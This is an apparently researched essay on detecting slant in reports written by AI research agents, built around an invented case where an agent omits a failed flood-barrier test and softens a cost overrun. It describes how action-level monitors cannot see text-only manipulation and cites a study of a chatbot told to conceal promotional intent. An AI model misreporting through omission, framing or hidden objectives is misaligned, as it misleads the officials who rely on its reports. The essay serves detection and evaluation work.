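# Detecting slant in AI-written analysis when no rule is broken

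## How AI drafts a report, and what checks on its actions can see

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that generates text) with tools for tasks such as searching the web, opening files, running code or sending messages. Many people now use agents for research. They ask a question, and the agent reads far more than they would have and returns a report with citations. Luo, Chen and colleagues observe in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) that users often take these reports directly as research conclusions.

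A report can mislead its reader without containing a false sentence. Slant is a directional gap between the impression a report gives and what the available evidence supports. Developers have built many security checks around agents, but most examine actions, such as which files the agent opened and where it sent the data. An agent can write a slanted report without taking any forbidden action.

### Four steps from question to report

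Commercial research agents can visit hundreds of web pages in minutes before writing. Their designs vary a lot, but Luo and colleagues reduce them to four stages. In planning, the agent splits the question into smaller ones, turns those into search queries, and decides after each round whether to follow up, change direction or stop. In retrieval, it runs the queries, picks which results to open, and collects the documents into a source pool. It then weighs the evidence by removing duplicates, judging which sources to believe, settling conflicts and extracting the key points. Finally, it writes the report.

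In practice the agent repeats the first three steps many times, because what it has just read shapes its next query. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI systems for research work, describes otherwise different agents as converging on one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. This repetition can reinforce an early slant. If the agent searches for a contractor's successes, it finds successes, and those results shape its next query.

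Luo and colleagues separate retrieval from weighing because fetching the wrong material and relying on the wrong material are different failures. Weighing is much harder to observe because of how agents run. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop. The model generates a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its parameters. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the model's working context, and the loop starts again. Planning and retrieval therefore produce tool calls that anyone with the log can read. Weighing and writing happen mostly between the calls, in the text the model generates, and most systems leave the model to judge a source's credibility.

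### The flood-barrier contract

In an invented case, a public agency asks an AI agent whether to extend a contractor's flood-barrier contract. The agent has permission only to read the project file and save one report in the agency's own folder. The file holds ten findings, six for extension and four against. Two of the four are decisive: the barrier failed a test, and the work ran over budget.

The agent reads the whole file and writes a report that recommends extension with high confidence. This is what happened to the ten findings on the way:

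| Finding in the file | Weight | In the report |
|---|---|---|
| Six findings for extension | Ordinary | All six stated |
| Failed test | Decisive, against | Left out |
| Cost overrun | Decisive, against | Stated, and called "within expectations" |
| Minor complaint | Small, against | Left out |
| One further finding | Small, against | Stated |

Every factual sentence in the report is defensible. The eight findings it includes are all in the file. Large public works often run over budget, so "within expectations" is at least arguable. Nobody told the agent to list every finding, and the agency did ask for a recommendation. Still, an official who reads only the report will think there are six points for extension and two weak ones against it, and will not learn that the barrier failed its test.

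### What action-level controls inspect

An action-level control checks what an agent does (its permissions, tool calls and data flows) rather than the content of its text.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys work on agent permissions and gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review the draft, and delivers the result. The assistant needs authorisation at four points: reading the records, delegating the review, passing material to an outside processing service, and releasing the report. All four concern access or disclosure. Release can also require a reviewer's approval, and the reviewer might well notice a problem in the report, but the control itself only establishes that the approval took place.

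Other controls examine each operation just before it runs. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts the requests that an agent's tools make to the operating system and has a language model judge whether each one is safe and necessary for the task. In the paper's tests on software-engineering agents, this cut the success rate of 340 attacks from 99.41% to 10.59%, while only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed.

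Data-flow rules attach labels to information and carry the labels along as the agent uses it. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies such rules to an agent's command line, gives the standard confidentiality rule: data may leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. The software checks the labels against policy before each call the agent makes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a scheme in which calls without consequences are always allowed.

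If the flood-barrier agent tried to email the project file to a rival bidder, the permission check would block the attempt, because the agent isn't allowed to send email. Even if it were allowed, the data-flow rule would stop the message before it was sent, because the file's label restricts it to agency staff.

None of these checks stops the slanted report. The agent has permission to open the documents it uses and to save the file where it does, and all the readers are allowed to see the material. A fair report on the same contract would produce the same calls, in the same order, to the same folder, so any rule based only on those features must pass both reports or block both. A rule could also cover the text of the saved file, but then someone has to specify what a fair text looks like, and that is a different kind of check that can fail in different ways. Labels that separate trusted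 data from untrusted data don't help either, because every finding in the report comes from the agency's own file.

The action log's one remaining use is to show that the agent opened the record of the failed test, so failing to find it can't be the reason the agent left it out of the report.

### Limits that the defences state themselves

Much of this research addresses prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. Several of the papers that propose defences state what those defences don't cover.

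*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) tests why an agent makes a given tool call. It re-runs the step with the influence of outside material reduced, and blocks the call if it disappears or changes substantially. No attack in a fixed test set succeeded. Under "Explicit Non-goals", the paper excludes attacks that work through text alone, such as a biased review of a scientific paper.

The exclusion follows from their formal model. At step *t* the agent's action *A<sub>t</sub>* has two parts, an optional piece of text *R<sub>t</sub>* and a set of tool calls *C<sub>t</sub>*. The run ends when *C<sub>t</sub>* is empty, and the agent then gives its final answer or asks the user to clarify. The defence tests the calls in *C<sub>t</sub>*, so it has nothing to test when the agent delivers its report as a final answer. If the agent saves the report with a tool, as in the flood-barrier case, the defence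 tests that call, but the call passes because the user asked for a report.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. Its defence learns what an agent's legitimate runs look like and flags actions that fall outside the pattern. It represents a run as τ = (*u*, *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c<sub>n</sub>*), where *u* is the user's request and each *c* is a tool call. The paper notes that a full run also includes the model's final response, but omits it because the system intercepts tool calls. On two standard test suites, the system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and let through 95.1% of legitimate runs. The paper lists an incorrectly summarised email among its exclusions, because there is no call to intercept.

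Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare a family of such systems, which they say protect the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of data the agent can reach. When they ran one of the systems, Progent, on a small open model, it cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. They write that controlling actions does nothing about a misleading summary, which falls outside both protections, and they expect this gap to grow as people act on more text written by agents. Joos and Pradel similarly exclude behaviour that departs from the task without directly causing harm. That would leave out the flood-barrier report, which causes no harm until an official signs the extension.

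These seem like sensible engineering decisions, because a security rule should depend on questions with definite answers, such as whether a recipient may read a file. But the exclusion matters more for research agents than for most others. Luo and colleagues describe the report as a research agent's only way of affecting the outside world and say the harm lies mainly in the report's content, though they note that some recent products also send emails and fill in forms.

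Security practitioners have started to list the wider risk. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) presents a top ten of agent risks from OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. The ninth entry covers people who over-trust an agent's confident summaries and recommendations. It assumes that an attacker exploits this trust, but the problem in the flood-barrier case can arise without one.

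### Where slant comes from

A model may lean without being prompted to. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, collected 148,302 Swedish-language texts from six models on 107 policy proposals ahead of Sweden's 2026 election. They found no clear preference for any party, but they did find variation by issue and writing task, with Grok furthest from the other models on topics such as migration, crime and gender. A model that looks neutral on average can therefore still be slanted on the question a user asks.

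The user's wording can also introduce slant. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a model wrote up statistical results in response to requests that ranged from neutral to openly partisan. When the request was brutally critical and the effect in the data was real, 97% of the responses showed unwarranted scepticism. When the request pushed for significance and the study was too small to settle anything, every response was too confident that no effect existed. Outside those two combinations, the facts mostly stayed accurate, but the tone shifted far more widely. An official who asks the agent to "make the case for extending" may get slant that a plain question would not have produced.

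A third origin of slant is a skewed set of sources, which can lean one way even when every document in it is accurate. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) studies this situation.

The last is a hidden objective, a goal the agent pursues without the reader's knowledge. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue after secretly marking a fifth of it as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did. When the chatbot was also told to conceal its intent, the share fell to 40.7%, still well above the search engine's, and only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias. The experiment shows how well a concealed aim can work, but it doesn't show how often research agents have one,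 because it tested shopping conversations and the researchers supplied the objective.

The flood-barrier report fits three of these origins about equally well. The model might favour incumbents, the official might have worded the request hopefully, or someone might have told the agent to favour the contractor. Only skewed sources can be ruled out, because the file held all ten findings. The finished text looks the same in all three cases, so detecting the slant doesn't identify its cause.

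### Detectors and their two error rates

If checks on actions cannot judge a text, a person or a model has to read it. The reader is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades or classifies text written by another model. In the simplest setup, the judge receives a report with a question such as "does this steer the reader?" and answers yes or no.

Two numbers describe how well any such detector performs. The detection rate is the share of slanted reports it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound reports it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

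In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) asked LLM judges to spot covert manipulation in short chatbot answers, without telling the judges what kind to look for. OpenAI's o3 flagged only 3% of the clean answers but detected only 48% of the manipulative ones. Claude Opus 4 detected 98% but also flagged 66% of the clean answers. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, detected 73% with a false alarm rate of 10%. Its predecessor, GPT-4.1, detected 80% with a false alarm rate of 19%. The researchers regard short answers with the manipulation visible in the text as close to a best case, and the results don't carry over directly to long reports.

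How useful a flag is depends on a third quantity, the share of reports that are slanted to begin with. Write *D* for the detection rate, *F* for the false alarm rate and *p* for that share. The chance that a flagged report really is slanted is then

*D* × *p* / (*D* × *p* + *F* × (1 − *p*)).

A detector that does well in a published test can still raise mostly false alarms at work if few of the reports it checks are slanted. If 50 of an agency's 1,000 reports are slanted, a judge with GPT-5.4's rates flags about 37 of them, along with 95 of the 950 sound ones, so roughly 28% of its flags are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are slanted, the figure drops to about 7%. In a test set where half the items are bad, like the one Srivastav and colleagues built, about 88% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

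The judge's input also matters. A judge that receives only the flood-barrier report might flag the phrase "within expectations" or the high confidence, but it can't detect the failed test without the project file.

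## What counts as slant

Slant can be defined more exactly as the difference between two probabilities. For a conclusion such as "extending the flood-barrier contract will serve the agency better than ending it", let *e* be its probability given the available evidence, and *r* the probability a careful reader would assign it after reading only the report. The slant on that conclusion is *r* − *e*, which is positive if the report leans towards the conclusion and negative if it leans against it.

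Suppose the ten findings in the project file justify about 30% confidence in extension, and the official comes away 85% sure. The slant is then 55 points towards extension. Nobody can estimate *e* that precisely from a file, and competent people might put it anywhere from 20% to 40%. If the report left the official at 38%, calling the report slanted would claim more precision than the evidence allows. *r* also depends on the audience, because an engineer might wonder why a report on a flood barrier never mentions a test, while an official new to the job might not.

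### Fabrication, error, disagreement and advocacy

A fabricated claim has no basis in the sources. If the agent wrote that the barrier had passed its test, anyone could show this was false by looking up the test record. Fabrication can produce slant, but an analysis can also be slanted when every sentence in it checks out. Some fields rarely measure even fabrication. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of AI in intelligence work that draws on public information. More than twenty named hallucination (fabrication by a model) as a concern, but only one system had its hallucination rate measured end to end, at 4% under favourable conditions. The review also found little work on verification and reporting, the stages where a reviewer would look for slant.

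A careless agent will drop some findings that favour extension and some that count against it, so over many runs on the same file its reports should scatter around *e*. If the agent leans, the average of its reports sits to one side of *e*. A single report is weak evidence of a lean. The flood-barrier report departs from the file three times (two omissions and a softened cost overrun), always in favour of extension. If each departure were equally likely to go either way, that would happen one time in eight. The report misleads the official whether the cause is carelessness or a lean, so the definition counts the gap in a single report as slant in both cases.

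When analysts disagree honestly, readers can see the reasons for the disagreement. Two analysts can read the same ten findings and disagree about extension because one thinks the fault behind the failed test is easy to fix. That analyst reports the failed test and explains why it matters little, so the official can disagree.

With open advocacy, the reader knows the writer is arguing one side. If the official asks for the strongest case for extension and receives a document with that title, they can discount it, and *r* may stay close to *e*. The same text becomes slanted once someone passes it to a superior as a neutral assessment.

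### "Every sentence is true and cited, so the report is fair"

People who defend a report this way usually state only the first two of the premises they need:

1. Every factual sentence in the report is true.
2. Every factual sentence cites a source that supports it.
3. The report includes everything in its sources that would change the reader's conclusion.
4. The wording, order and emphasis give each fact roughly the weight it deserves.
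5. The sources are a fair sample of the available evidence.
6. The verdict goes no further than the facts in the report.

The flood-barrier report can fully satisfy the first two, and a reviewer who follows its citations will find nothing wrong. The citations lead only to material in the file that the report uses, so they won't lead the reviewer to the failed test.

The argument fails at the third premise because the agent left out a decisive finding, which is omission. It also fails at the fourth, because "within expectations" makes a decisive overrun sound routine, which is framing. The fifth premise holds here only because the agency's file happened to be complete. An agent that had searched the web could easily have found one-sided sources. The sixth also holds, because six points for extension and two weak ones against do support a confident recommendation. It would have failed if the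 agent had recommended the contractor for every barrier in the region. That would be conclusion drift, a verdict that goes beyond the report's own evidence.

Psychologists call the use of true statements to mislead "paltering". *JANUS* (2026), a study of distortion in factually grounded AI text, draws on research on paltering and older work on framing.

The best-known figures on true but misleading content come from research on Facebook. Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers*, an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector, write that accurate but misleading posts cast 46 times as much doubt on vaccines as posts that fact-checkers had flagged. The number comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. According to Allen's summary in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and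 Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2025), the researchers ran experiments with 18,725 people, then used crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate the effect of 13,206 vaccine links on about 233 million US users.

According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, flagged links drew 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links in the first three months of 2021. The researchers estimated that these links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per user, compared with 2.28 points for unflagged vaccine-sceptical content. More than 50 million users saw a single *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination.

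The original wording is more careful than the Media Bias Detector's. Allen and colleagues measured *unflagged* content, meaning content that fact-checkers had not marked, and nobody verified that every link was accurate. The factor of 46 comes from people's greater exposure to unflagged content. Per view, the flagged posts did more to put people off, so the study gives no reason to think that a slanted report misleads its one reader more than a false report would. The weakness of fact-checking as a filter does carry over to AI reports. By these estimates, the content that fact-checkers had flagged accounted for only about 2% of the combined effect.

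In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen describes a headline that shows the mechanism more clearly. The most popular Facebook story before the 2020 US election was about military ballots in the trash, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The story was real, but the headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

Tohidi and Haider's own experiment is closer to reading a report. They collected facts from real coverage of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate rise in March 2023 and had a GPT model write different articles from them. One version, for instance, used 16 positive facts and another used 16 negative facts. Gardiner and colleagues report that reading a single slightly skewed article shifted people's views, and that negative skew had the stronger effect.

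### Four ways to mislead

Information Manipulation Theory, which the communication scholar Steven McCornack published in 1992, classifies misleading messages by how the speaker handles information. McCornack had asked students what they would say in situations that tempt people to lie. He expected to sort their answers into true and false, but most mixed the two.

He explained the pattern with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives enough information and that the information is true, relevant and clear. A speaker who breaks one of these expectations without showing it misleads listeners, because they still rely on it. Silence about the failed test is effective because the official assumes that a report on a flood barrier would mention a failed test, and so concludes that there wasn't one.

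| Dimension | How it misleads | Flood-barrier example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Too little of the relevant information | The agent leaves out the failed test |
| Quality | False or distorted information | In a variant, the agent writes that the barrier passed |
| Relation | Irrelevant material in place of an answer | In a variant, the official asks about tests and the agent describes the contractor's punctuality |
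| Manner | Vague or obscure wording | The agent calls the overrun "within expectations" |

*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for scoring AI text on these four dimensions. In one example, a model promotes a college with low enrolment and no elite partnerships. The model doesn't mention the lack of partnerships (quantity), answers the enrolment problem by talking about mentorship (relation) and describes the rest vaguely (manner).

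The theory fits slant only partly. Its quality dimension mostly covers fabrication, which a fact-check can find. It also starts from what the speaker already knows, so it doesn't cover an agent whose searches never found the contrary evidence. McCornack later called it a framework for describing deception more than a theory, and published a revised version with colleagues in 2014. In *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026), the first formal test of that revision, Morrison et al. found that people's deceptive messages contained false information more often than vague wording, and vague wording more often than irrelevance. This is hard to reconcile with Cai and colleagues' summary of the original theory, in which human deception rarely involves outright fabrication. Fact-checking is still worth doing, though it can't establish that a report is fair.

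### Four baselines

To estimate *e*, a reviewer needs a baseline to compare the report with. The most direct choice is the material the agent worked from. The reviewer lists the findings in the project file, checks which ones reached the report, and compares the weight each one has in the two places. Cai and colleagues use this baseline, and it would expose the missing test at once. But it doesn't check whether the sources themselves were slanted, so if the agent had read only the contractor's website, a report faithful to those pages would pass. Reviewers also have to decide which findings are decisive, and they may disagree.

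A reviewer can also compare the agent with itself. In a paired-request test, the reviewer gives the same model two mirror-image requests, here whether to extend the contract and whether to end it, with the same file attached. If the barrier's failed test appears only in the second answer, the wording of the request determined whether the official would learn about it. This comparison is easy to run because the reviewer doesn't need a view on the right answer, but it measures only consistency. An agent would pass if it left the failed test out of both answers, or if it exaggerated equally in the direction of each request. Unequal answers can also be correct, because if the barrier failed its test, the argument that it is safe should be weaker than the argument that it is unsafe.

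A reviewer with more money could give the file to perhaps twenty competent analysts working separately. If eighteen of them put the chance of extension below 40%, a report that leads its reader to estimate 85% is hard to defend. This baseline measures how much room the evidence leaves for honest disagreement, but analysts with similar training may share a blind spot. A slanted report can also fall within the analysts' range if the agent picked, from several defensible analyses, the one that suited the contractor.

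The last candidate is a professional standard. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets one out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current text apart from later technical amendments, has five standards, and the fifth contains nine more detailed rules of "tradecraft". Timeliness and relevance to the customer have little to do with slant, but most of the others bear on it:

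| Standard or rule | What analysts must do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Consider other perspectives and contrary information | Omission |
| Political independence | Avoid shaping the analysis for an audience, agenda or policy | Slant from the request or a hidden objective |
| All available sources | Use all relevant information and identify critical gaps | One-sided sources |
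| Source quality | Describe credibility, motivation and possible bias | One-sided sources |
| Uncertainty | Explain the likelihood, the confidence and the basis for both | Conclusion drift |
| Facts and judgements | Keep information apart from assumptions and judgements | Framing |
| Alternatives | Assess plausible rival hypotheses | Choice among defensible analyses |
| Argumentation | Support judgements and acknowledge significant contrary information | Omission, conclusion drift |
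| Accuracy | Make difficult judgements, and make them clearly | False balance |

The directive is specific in places, requiring, for example, that "likely" mean a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. The flood-barrier report would fail the rule on contrary information because of the missing test. It would probably fail the one on uncertainty too, unless the agent explained the basis for its high confidence.

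Still, a standard like this mostly describes features that good reports share. An agent could mention the failed test in half a sentence on page nine and argue that it had acknowledged the contrary information. The accuracy rule requires that the customer receive the message "the analyst intended to send", so an analyst who clearly conveyed a deliberately skewed message would satisfy that clause, though not the one on objectivity. A written standard also depends on people who are free to apply it. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, describes a campaign of firings and clearance revocations that is teaching US intelligence staff to stay silent.

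### Hard cases

Evidence is sometimes lopsided. If nine of the ten findings had counted against extension and the tenth was trivial, a fair report would consist almost entirely of criticism. It would lead its reader to the conclusion the evidence supports, even though a reviewer who counted positive and negative sentences would call it biased.

False balance is the reverse problem, in which a report gives two positions similar standing when the evidence strongly favours one. Suppose five independent tests found that the barrier leaks, and only the contractor's own engineer disputes them. The evidence might then put the probability of a leak at 95%. If the agent writes that experts disagree, the official may come away believing the probability is 50%, which is a slant of 45 points. If the agent had written that the barrier certainly leaks, the error would have been 5 points. A detector that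 rewards an even-handed tone would score the first report higher, even though it is less accurate. A paired-request test wouldn't help much either, because an agent that answers "experts disagree" to both requests looks consistent. The directive is more useful, because it bars analysts from avoiding difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

A one-page limit forces the agent to leave things out, and omissions alone don't make the page slanted. The reviewer can ask whether restoring an item would noticeably change the reader's conclusion. The six ordinary findings that favor extension would fit into a sentence or two, leaving room for the failed test. The limit is therefore a good reason to drop the minor complaint, but not the test. If the decisive findings don't fit, the agent can say that the page is a selection and make a less confident recommendation.

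A slanted report can also reach the correct conclusion. Suppose the agency extends the contract and the contractor repairs the barrier before the first flood. The report was still slanted, because slant depends on how the report compares with the evidence available when the agent wrote it. A fair report can likewise recommend something that turns out badly.

In a harder version of this case, no other firm could finish the work before the flood season, so the evidence, including the failed test, supports 80% confidence in extension. The agent omits the test, and the official ends up 80% confident. The report has no slant on whether to extend, but it has a large slant on whether the barrier works, and an official who doesn't know about the failure won't order a repair. Most reports that inform a decision contain several conclusions, so a reviewer has to say which one a report is slanted on.

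### Setting intent aside

The definition doesn't refer to what the agent was trying to do. Cai and colleagues give a practical reason for auditing text without judging intent. Establishing from the outside whether a model knowingly chose to deceive remains an open problem, and even a reliable answer wouldn't show which facts the model had distorted or how. An audit of the text can show that, so the official can put the failed test back into the report.

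Intent may also be the wrong concept for a language model. *a criteron for deception*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines deception without it. A speaker deceives a listener with a statement *s* when the speaker expects *s* to make the listener more surprised on learning the truth as the speaker understands it:

E[*S*(*ω* | *s*)] > E[*S*(*ω*)], where *S*(*x*) = −ln *p*(*x*).

Here *ω* is the true state of the world, *p* is the listener's probability, and the expectation E is the speaker's. Suppose the official initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the barrier failed a test, and the report's silence lowers this to 10%. The official's surprise on learning of the failure then rises from 0.69 to 2.30. If the agent's model of the official predicted that rise, the report was deceptive in this sense, even if the agent misled the official only as a by-product of pursuing another goal.

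But this definition still depends on what the speaker believes, which raises an objection. If the agent misread the test record as a pass, it left out the failure without deceiving anyone, yet an audit of the text flags the report anyway. Ordinary concepts also distinguish deception from honest omission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition of lying is stating something you don't believe with the intention that someone else believe it. *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, a conceptual map for ethics, separates both lying and deception from withholding information. Cai and colleagues drop the question of intent but call their score a "deception index", which invites an accusation that the text alone can't support. Their main test also used scenarios designed to push models into deceiving, so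 it provides little evidence of how the score treats honest mistakes.

Calling the report "slanted" avoids the accusation, but the objection is also practical. If the agent misread one record, the agency can correct the report, but if someone instructed the agent to favour the contractor, every report it has written for the agency is suspect. The official can tell from the text not to rely on this report, but deciding whether to keep using the agent requires evidence from more than one report.

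## Framing: the same facts, a different impression

The flood-barrier report called the cost overrun "within expectations". The agent could also have called it "a serious overrun" or just given the figure, and a fact-checker would have passed all three versions. Framing is wording, order and emphasis that change a reader's impression while the stated facts stay the same. Order alone can be enough. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speech that was well received but contained controversial claims. The speech sounds better or worse depending on which of those two facts comes last.

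To detect framing, researchers have compared a text with its source, with the same model's answer to an opposite request, and with an earlier draft.

### Comparing the sentiment of source and summary

The cheapest method needs only a classifier. It labels the source positive, negative or neutral, then labels the summary the same way, and a mismatch counts as a change of framing. Over *n* pairs, the framing-change rate is

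*φ* = (number of pairs whose two labels differ) / *n*.

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, applied this to five families of models and found a change in 26.42% of cases. The team's preprint, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), had reported 21.86% from fewer models. Most of the models were small, and one was GPT-3.5-turbo, so we can't infer much from either figure about the agents people use now.

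For the preprint, the researchers used 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN, with GPT-4o-mini as the classifier. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 24.8% of the interview summaries changed label, but only 0.2% went from positive to negative or the reverse. The rest moved into or out of neutral, and two careful readers could easily disagree about those labels. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so these models mostly toned down praise.

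A changed label doesn't show that a summary is unfair, either. One of the preprint's examples is a long review of a Samsung tablet. The customer likes the apps and the price, complains about the storage, the battery and the speakers, and is returning it. The classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. Yet the summary mentions the good points, the main faults and the return, and a shopper who read nothing else would have roughly the right idea of the review.

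The flood-barrier case has the same problem. A sentiment classifier might well label the mixed project file neutral and the agent's report positive, and that mismatch would be a correct warning. But a fair report would give the failed test a lot of weight, and because the classifier measures how pleasant a text sounds, it could easily label that report negative, which is also a mismatch. A third report that left out the failed test and kept a flat tone might match the file's label.

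Alessa and colleagues also measured emphasis. They cut each source into thirds and counted a summary as front-loaded if it resembled the first third noticeably more than the middle third. That happened in 10.12% of cases. The measure excludes the last third, so it wouldn't detect an agent that neglected the end of a file.

Large framing changes affect readers. In a study described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points. The researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, which were rare in the preprint's data, so an ordinary summary probably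 has a much smaller effect.

### The paired-request test

A sentiment classifier needs a source to compare with, while the paired-request test, with its two mirror-image requests, needs only the model. The best-known version comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, such as persuasive essays for the Democratic and the Republican position on healthcare. The pairs cover nine types of task, including stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the answers in three ways:

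- Even-handedness: whether both answers are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, through caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals: whether the model declines to help.

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test can still identify a model like Llama 4, but it hardly separates the better ones because their scores are so close to 100%.

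The score also depends on how the grader defines "even-handed". When Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 grade the same pairs, they agreed on 92%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The two models disagreed most when grading Llama 4. According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked, or in which one side got a clearly more persuasive text. Claude failed those pairs. LLM judges also have biases, but here the two models were applying different standards. Claude's standard is more useful for detecting slant, because a gap in persuasiveness is what sways the reader.

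OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each phrased in five ways, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A grader scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on each of five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. The company's models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than its predecessors'.

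OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes recipes and code, so the figure is a poor guide to bias in answers to political questions. The evaluation also excludes anything that involves web search, which a research agent uses for most of its work. Anthropic's evaluation covers one short request and one answer at a time. Neither tests anything close to an agent that reads a project file for ten minutes and then writes a report.

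### Equal help with unequal wording

A model can help both sides equally and still describe them differently. Phan and colleagues built a dataset, Polarized Contrastive Pairs, to separate how much a model helps each side from how it describes them. It contains 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of US politics, such as Obama and Reagan, with prompts to argue for and against each one. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and attributed the harms it did list to extremist movements, particular governments and patriarchal interpretations.

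Two metrics come out of this. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge reads both answers together and checks them against a list of 38 techniques, including selective caveats, loaded words, and blaming an institution in one answer but only individuals in the other. It then records no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, a judge rates each answer on its own as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. The researchers average each set of scores into a percentage. They also ran several of the models on Anthropic's even-handedness pairs:

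| Model | Even-handedness | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

GPT-5.5 looks close to fair in the first column and far from it in the second. Both results can be right because the first column mostly measures whether each side gets comparable help, while the second measures how the answers describe their subjects, which matters more for framing. The 38% score includes partial credit for pairs with slight bias, so it isn't the share of pairs that passed. A judge looking for 38 techniques will also often find one, which can lower the score. The ranking of models held up across several judges, so it is safer to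 rely on than the percentages.

The researchers use two metrics because a model can score well on either one alone without answering well. A model that hedges everything is consistent but useless, and one that adopts whatever view the request contains is helpful but slanted both ways. Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency measures average helpfulness. Since the judge rates the answers separately, a model that helps one side fully and refuses the other gets the same average as one that half-helps both. Only the joint reading of the two answers tests whether the model treats both sides alike.

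The researchers trained the model in the last row of the table to do well on these two qualities, so its high scores on them aren't surprising. The rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's pairs, which use quite different requests, is better evidence that the training changed something general.

### Where a neutral answer lands

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) measured neutral texts by comparing them with texts arguing for and against a position. They had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages, producing about 74,000 passages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers converted every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. They trained a simple classifier on the twenty one-sided passages to tell the two sides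 apart, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for). Their average score is the model's neutral point.

The neutral point changed with the language of the request. Of the variation that model, language and topic could explain, terms involving language accounted for 62% and terms involving the model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic. The study can't fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of how the prompts were translated into it, but an agency that tests an agent in English still has little reason to trust the result for reports in Thai.

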